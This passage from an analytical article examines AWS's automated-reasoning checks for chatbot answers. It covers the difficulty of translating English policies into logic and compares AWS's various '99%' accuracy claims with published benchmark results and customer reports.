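where the *A*s are the allow statements, the *D*s are the deny statements and ∨ means "or". Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, the AWS tool that turns policies into such formulas and gives them to a solver.

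Their example is a folder of course files. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova can check whether X allows any request that Y denies, and the solver proves there is none. But Y allows many requests that X doesn't. Its only deny statement applies to students, so a stranger can read the answers. Testing Y by logging in as a student would never reveal this, whereas the solver covers every possible request. Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answers 99% of policy questions in under 160 milliseconds.

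AWS has run this technique at very large scale, which is a strong precedent for the solver. A leave policy with a few dozen rules should usually be easy by comparison.

It is a much weaker precedent for the translation. An access policy is written in a formal language, which AWS's own software enforces according to fixed definitions. AWS's engineers had to work out how to encode that language only once, and the encoding applies to every customer's policy without a language model having to interpret words like "deny". A leave policy and the questions about it are in English. Employees write things like "I started last spring" or "I do four long days", and the models have to interpret each sentence afresh. Deo's remark is accurate, but years of checking permissions provide no evidence about how often the models translate English correctly.

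Even for permissions, someone has to decide what the policy ought to do. Policy Y is clear but would still be a disaster. In *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, Backes, Berrueco and colleagues describe the engine they built for Access Analyzer, which summarizes who has access to a resource. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* explains that the service then asks customers which access they intended, so they don't have to write a formal specification. This is easier than reviewing a leave policy, because an administrator can usually tell whether strangers should have access to a folder, but deciding whether forty rules faithfully capture a handbook takes much more work.

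### How AWS answers the translation problem

In Amazon Science's *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning*, Byron Cook, who founded AWS's automated reasoning group, lists translation as the first challenge. His example is a benefit for people with a contract for at least 0.2 of a full-time job. An employee who says they "spend 20% of my time at work" might be describing their contract, or just how they divide up their week. AWS translates the statement several times and has a solver test whether the results are equivalent. If they aren't, the chatbot can ask the employee about the contract.

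"The more you do that, so the more confident you got the translation right," Cook told Software Engineering Daily. That holds to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If five models each misread a sentence 5% of the time, independently, all five will misread it only about three times in ten million. But the models use the same variable descriptions, and probably share much of their training data, so their mistakes won't be independent. Repeated translation should work well on visibly ambiguous sentences, like Cook's, but it offers much less protection when the reading that seems obvious is wrong, as with the part-time employee doing overtime.

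The second difficulty Cook describes is deciding what the rules are. Rules change, contradict each other and have corner cases that few people know. Cook told VentureBeat about colleagues with logic backgrounds who argued over what was true and realized, five or six messages later, that the tool was right. The tool can settle such an argument once everyone accepts the rules, but the rules themselves may be wrong. Cook told Software Engineering Daily that it is "fairly common" for customers to find mistakes in their own policies when they bring them into a system like this.

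Neha Rungta, AWS's director of applied science, who worked on Access Analyzer, made a similar point when the preview launched. Rungta said in AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024) that the main cost of automated reasoning is in developing and testing the rules, which takes expertise in both logic and the subject. "How do you know that your rules are right for a complex system?" Rungta asked. "That's not easy."

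The third difficulty is that the software cannot answer some questions. A policy could even include a rule that grants access if and only if the check returns "no". Cook says the check will return "Unknown" in such a case, because AWS chose consistency over always having an answer. That is the right choice for a bank or an insurer, provided its staff can handle the unanswered questions.

AWS has since automated more of the work of testing and revising the rules. In November 2025 it began generating test questions and answers from the source document, as described in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). In June 2026 it added tools that repair policies and rewrite unclear variable descriptions, as described in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). The repair tool proposes a change,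 simulates its effect on the saved tests and adjusts it if they still fail, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*.

This should save reviewers a lot of time and reduce the burden that Rungta described, but it also makes the policy only as good as the tests. If a model extracts "at least 12 months" as "more than 12 months", a similar model may make the same mistake when it writes the tests, or may never test exactly 12 months. Either way, every test would pass despite the error. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust*, published in February 2026, Cook still named "getting autoformalization right", the automatic translation of ordinary language into logic, as one of the field's biggest challenges. For now, a careful reviewer should write some tests by hand at and on either side of every threshold, such as 11, 12 and 13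 months for the leave policy.

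## What AWS's accuracy figures claim and what supports them

AWS's best-known accuracy figure for Automated Reasoning checks is "up to 99%". The solver's logic is sound, so the remaining 1% must come from errors in the translation or the rules. AWS and its staff have worded the claim in several ways since 2024, and the wordings don't all describe the same quantity.

### The claims in order

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*, published on December 3, 2024, promised "a verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate. The solver proves only that the translated claim follows from the formal policy.

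In the same notice, AWS called itself the "first and only major cloud provider" to build automated reasoning into its generative AI products. Amazon went further in a press release, calling the feature "the first and only generative AI safeguard that helps prevent factual errors" due to hallucination. Taken literally, that was false, because AWS's own contextual grounding check had been available for that purpose since July. A longer version later in the release adds "using logically accurate and verifiable reasoning", which is easier to defend. Leonid Feinberg, chief executive of Verax AI, disputed the novelty in ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*, pointing to similar moves by Guardrails AI and Nvidia NeMo, but didn't claim that either used a solver. AWS has also used the more modest phrase "first offering from a major cloud provider".

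The 99.9% figure comes from SiliconANGLE's July 2025 article based on Deo's interview. The article said the feature flags an answer for human review if the verifier can't reach 99.9% confidence, but that doesn't match the product. The confidence score measures agreement between translations, and AWS's researchers describe a system with three translating models, so the score can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A threshold of 0.999 would mean that all three must agree. The check also doesn't send anything to a human. AWS leaves that to the customer's application.

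AWS introduced the 99% figure in August 2025, when Automated Reasoning checks became generally available. Its launch post advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy", while AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". VentureBeat reported that AWS had claimed to catch nearly 100% of all hallucinations, which is a claim about wrong responses rather than correct ones. In February 2026, Byron Cook used a third wording in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning*, saying that the feature "can verify accuracy by up to 99%", and it's hard to say what that measures.

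AWS's guide for startups appeared in June 2026. In *Prove It, Part 1*, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) contrast automated reasoning with a model that is 95% sure of its output: "There is no confidence interval. The proof either exists or it does not." That is true of the solver. *Prove It, Part 2*, by the same authors, explains that AWS claims only "up to 99 percent" for the product because language models do the translating. AWS's copy of that post also says "There is no temperature knob" (temperature controls how random a model's output is), but a few paragraphs later it describes translation by several models "at different temperatures". A startup founder could easily miss that the first statement is about the solver and the second is about the product.

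### What 99% would allow

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong, and the check either labels each one VALID or does not. The table shows what 99% would mean under four interpretations.

| 99% is the share of… | What must happen | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| VALID verdicts that are right (precision) | At most 1 in 100 VALID answers is wrong | Only 100 answers get VALID, and 801 right ones don't |
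| right answers recognized (recall) | 891 of the 900 right answers get VALID | All 100 wrong answers get VALID too |
| wrong answers caught | 99 of the 100 wrong answers are stopped | All 900 right answers are stopped too |
| all verdicts that are right (accuracy) | 990 verdicts are right | The 10 mistakes are all wrong answers marked VALID |

A company that sends VALID answers straight to customers should care most about the first reading. The second is consistent with a check that lets through 991 answers, 100 of them wrong, which is a slightly higher error rate than with no check. Yet "accuracy at detecting correct responses" could easily mean the second.

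"Up to 99%" sets no minimum, so AWS's claim would still hold if a customer measured 60% on its own documents. AWS's figure for its grounding check, "over 75%", does set a lower bound. An upper bound is informative only if the seller also describes the conditions that produced it, and AWS names no test in either August 2025 announcement.

### The research paper

The test became public three months later, when Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that the system "exceeds 99% soundness". They described 99.9% as a goal for future research, whereas the SiliconANGLE article had presented that figure as a working threshold four months earlier. An, Bayless and colleagues give the full results in a later version of the paper.

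The team started from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under stated conditions. They made wrong answers by altering the right ones, for instance by deleting a condition or swapping yes for no. That gave 377 valid and 186 invalid answers. They tested each of the 563 answers three times, for 1,689 decisions. They used software to generate the formal policies, and nobody corrected them before the test.

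The researchers define soundness as one minus the share of all answers that the check wrongly marks VALID. There were 10 wrong approvals:

soundness = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

This is a fifth meaning of 99%, and the paper's other results rule out most of the earlier four. The system marked 179 answers VALID and 169 of them were right, so precision was 94.4%. It marked only 169 of the 1,131 right answers VALID, a recall of 14.9%. Overall accuracy was 42.4%. Of the four earlier meanings, the share of wrong answers caught comes closest to 99%, at 98.2%, if every wrong answer not marked VALID counts as caught.

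Buliani and colleagues nevertheless write in the startup guide that over 99% of the system's VALID flags were correct on this benchmark, and they refer readers to the paper, of which Buliani is also an author. That describes precision, but with precision at 94.4%, about one VALID flag in 18 was wrong, while the guide's figure implies fewer than one in 100. The guide may draw on another run of the test, but it seems more likely that it confuses soundness with precision.

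An and colleagues defend measuring soundness this way by saying that their customers, whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely any given request is to get a wrong approval. Operators have good reason to ask this, but the result depends on how often the chatbot is wrong to begin with. If 990 of 1,000 answers are right, a check that marks everything VALID has 99% soundness. A check that catches some of the errors of a worse chatbot can get the same score. A check that never marks anything VALID scores 100%. The researchers acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, which is why they also report recall.

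A third of the answers in this test were wrong, and most companies would hope for a chatbot that is wrong less often. The next table applies the paper's measured rates to the 900 right and 100 wrong answers. It includes two alternatives the team tested: Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging answers directly with extended thinking, and SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistency between several responses.

| Method | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Left to rewrite or review |
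|---|---|---|---|
| AWS check, three translations | 134 | 2 | 864 |
| AWS check, one translation | 252 | 5 | 743 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 495 | 9 | 496 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 777 | 21 | 202 |

On this mix, the AWS check's precision would be nearly 99%, because there are fewer wrong answers to approve by mistake. But the Claude judge would also meet AWS's 99% soundness target, with 9 wrong approvals in 1,000, and it would approve more than three times as many right answers as the AWS check. In the paper, only the AWS check and one academic system reached the target. That result partly reflects the test set, in which a third of the answers were wrong.

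Whether the AWS check's extra caution is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer costs. The check approves 7 fewer wrong answers than the Claude judge but leaves 368 more answers for people to review. At the startup guide's rate of $40 for an hour's review of 50 answers, or $0.80 each, the extra review would cost about $294. If reviewers catch every error, the AWS check is the better choice when a wrong answer costs more than about $42 on average, as it would for an insurer that loses $200 on each one.

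There are good reasons to be cautious about all of these numbers. The 10 wrong approvals could come from as few as four questions, since each question ran three times. The researchers warn that their altered answers may not resemble the mistakes models really make. AWS hasn't released the altered test set, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly. Sonnet 4.5 is also well behind current models, and better models should improve both the judge and the translation.

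### What vetting and rewriting add

The 14.9% recall is for policies that no human had corrected, so it understates what a careful customer could get. In a small case study with 62 test items, An and colleagues compared the software's original policy for Ryanair's customer service rules with a version that a person had spent several hours correcting. Correction raised the number of right answers recognized from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 out of 18.

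That is a real improvement, though the corrected policy still failed to recognize more than half of the right answers. The test included only 18 wrong answers. The policy approved none of them, but its true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15%. About two thirds of the tests weren't held out from the correction process, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should.

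AWS's main response to low recall is that the chatbot can use the check's finding to rewrite any answer that doesn't get a VALID verdict. The researchers tried this on human-vetted policies from six businesses, and three rounds of rewriting increased the share of VALID answers from 9% to 46%. It worked best on answers that were INVALID or SATISFIABLE, and poorly on ambiguous ones, where the policy usually needed fixing. The same check decided whether each rewrite had succeeded, so the 46% doesn't measure how many answers were true. A separate experiment is somewhat reassuring, because on 14 questions that the source documents couldn't answer, the loop ended with one wrongly approved answer, while the alternatives ended with 9 to 14.

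A single validation took 5 to 15 seconds on average, so rewriting an answer with three rounds of validation would be slow for live chat. The startup guide compares $13.60 a month for checking 100,000 answers with $80,000 for having people review them all. If 54% still lack a VALID verdict after rewriting and people review those, the bill is about $43,000, which is still a large saving but much smaller than the guide's.

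### Objections and a hands-on test

Peter van der Putten, who heads the AI lab at the software company Pegasystems and teaches at Leiden University, told ITPro that the preview was "interesting and original" but no "generic silver bullet". He expected it to be useful in narrow domains where the rules are known, and asked why a company wouldn't just give the rules to the chatbot, for instance through retrieval.

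The paper by An and colleagues gives an example that partly answers this. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season. The ordinary senior discount brings the price to $35.75, so "not enough" looks right. But buying $15 of park credit for $9 brings the total down to $35.34, even though using credit reduces the discount. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both had the full rules, and both accepted the wrong answer. The AWS check returned SATISFIABLE and produced a scenario in which the visitor gets in. These are old models and AWS picked the example, but it shows that a model can have the full rules and still fail to apply them correctly.

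The team also gave its extracted rules to a language model acting as judge. With the document alone, the judge approved 5.0% of wrong answers. With the rules alone, it approved 3.5% but also recognized fewer right answers. With both, it approved 7.1% of wrong answers. So van der Putten's suggestion isn't a full substitute for the solver, at least with the models in that test.

The most useful independent trial is a small one that the consulting firm tecRacer describes in *The cure?*. In September 2025 tecRacer invented an insurer that covers damage by mythical creatures, uploaded its rules and tried a few questions. One rule caps coverage at 50 zombies per incident. The chatbot answered that 51 zombies aren't covered, and the check labelled that answer VALID in one run and TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS in the next. TecRacer attributes this to randomness in the models, since it used "the very same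 data". But the printed questions differ by a word, with the client planning "to hold" the zombies in the first and "to held" them in the second. Either randomness or the grammatical error could have changed the verdict, and real customers often make such errors.

A more worrying result came when TecRacer asked whether a basic policy covers 5 vampires and 10 zombies kept together, and supplied the answer yes. The rules forbid keeping vampires and zombies in the same coverage area and cap vampires at four per household, so on a plain reading the answer breaks both rules. The check returned SATISFIABLE, meaning that the answer could be true, probably because the extracted rule prohibits cohabitation but doesn't connect that to coverage. TecRacer presents this as progress, because a vaguer version of the question had come back IMPOSSIBLE. Still, none of the printed results marks a wrong answer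 VALID, which fits the pattern in the paper, where few wrong answers were approved and many right ones were not.

AWS would say that the system is working as intended when it returns an ambiguous finding. Buliani and colleagues write that a sound system may leave some cases undecided. As early as the preview, AWS called high validation accuracy "an iterative process" and recommended using the checks alongside retrieval and contextual grounding checks. The combination makes sense because the grounding check can cover sentences for which the formal policy has no variables. Neither check can detect an outdated handbook, however, and AWS gives no accuracy figure for the combination.

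### Customer results

Cook told VentureBeat that some preview customers let AWS examine their data, and that the tool performed about as well as people with the rule book in front of them, but he gave no numbers to support the comparison.

AWS published a longer set of customer results on its Machine Learning Blog on April 16, 2026, a date given by AWS News. The text also appears in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*. Amazon's logistics division cut the time to review a proposed electric-vehicle charging site from about eight hours to minutes, with experts still making the decisions. The carmaker Lucid cut the time for financial forecasting from weeks to under a minute. First Education & Technology Group, which runs a learning system for students, reported up to 80% less effort in setting up rules and a response time of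 1.5 seconds, down from between 8 and 13 seconds.

These figures mostly measure time and effort, and none is an error rate. At Lucid, forecasting agents did work that used to take weeks, and the check tested whether their output followed financial rules. A forecast can follow every rule and still be badly wrong about next quarter's sales. The logistics case is better evidence that the product is useful, because formal rules suit tasks like comparing a proposal with a technical specification. That evidence would be stronger if AWS had published how often the experts overruled the tool.

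### After re:Invent 2026

AWS extended automated reasoning to agents at its conference in December 2026. Wheatley's *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (2026) reports that AWS Greenlight, now in preview, uses mathematical proofs to establish that an agent will stay within a company's rules. Unlike Automated Reasoning checks, which test a model's written output, Greenlight governs an agent's actions. AWS also previewed two Guardrails checks that use earlier turns of a conversation to look for prompt attacks and security threats. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) notes that AWS gave no performance figure for either check. AWS did not revise its 99% claim in any of these announcements.

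In an interview summarized in *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026), Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, described an airline that handles 100,000 rebookings a day, where a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 travelers. If the airline's chatbot also gave 100,000 answers a day, a check with exactly 99% soundness could approve 1,000 wrong ones.
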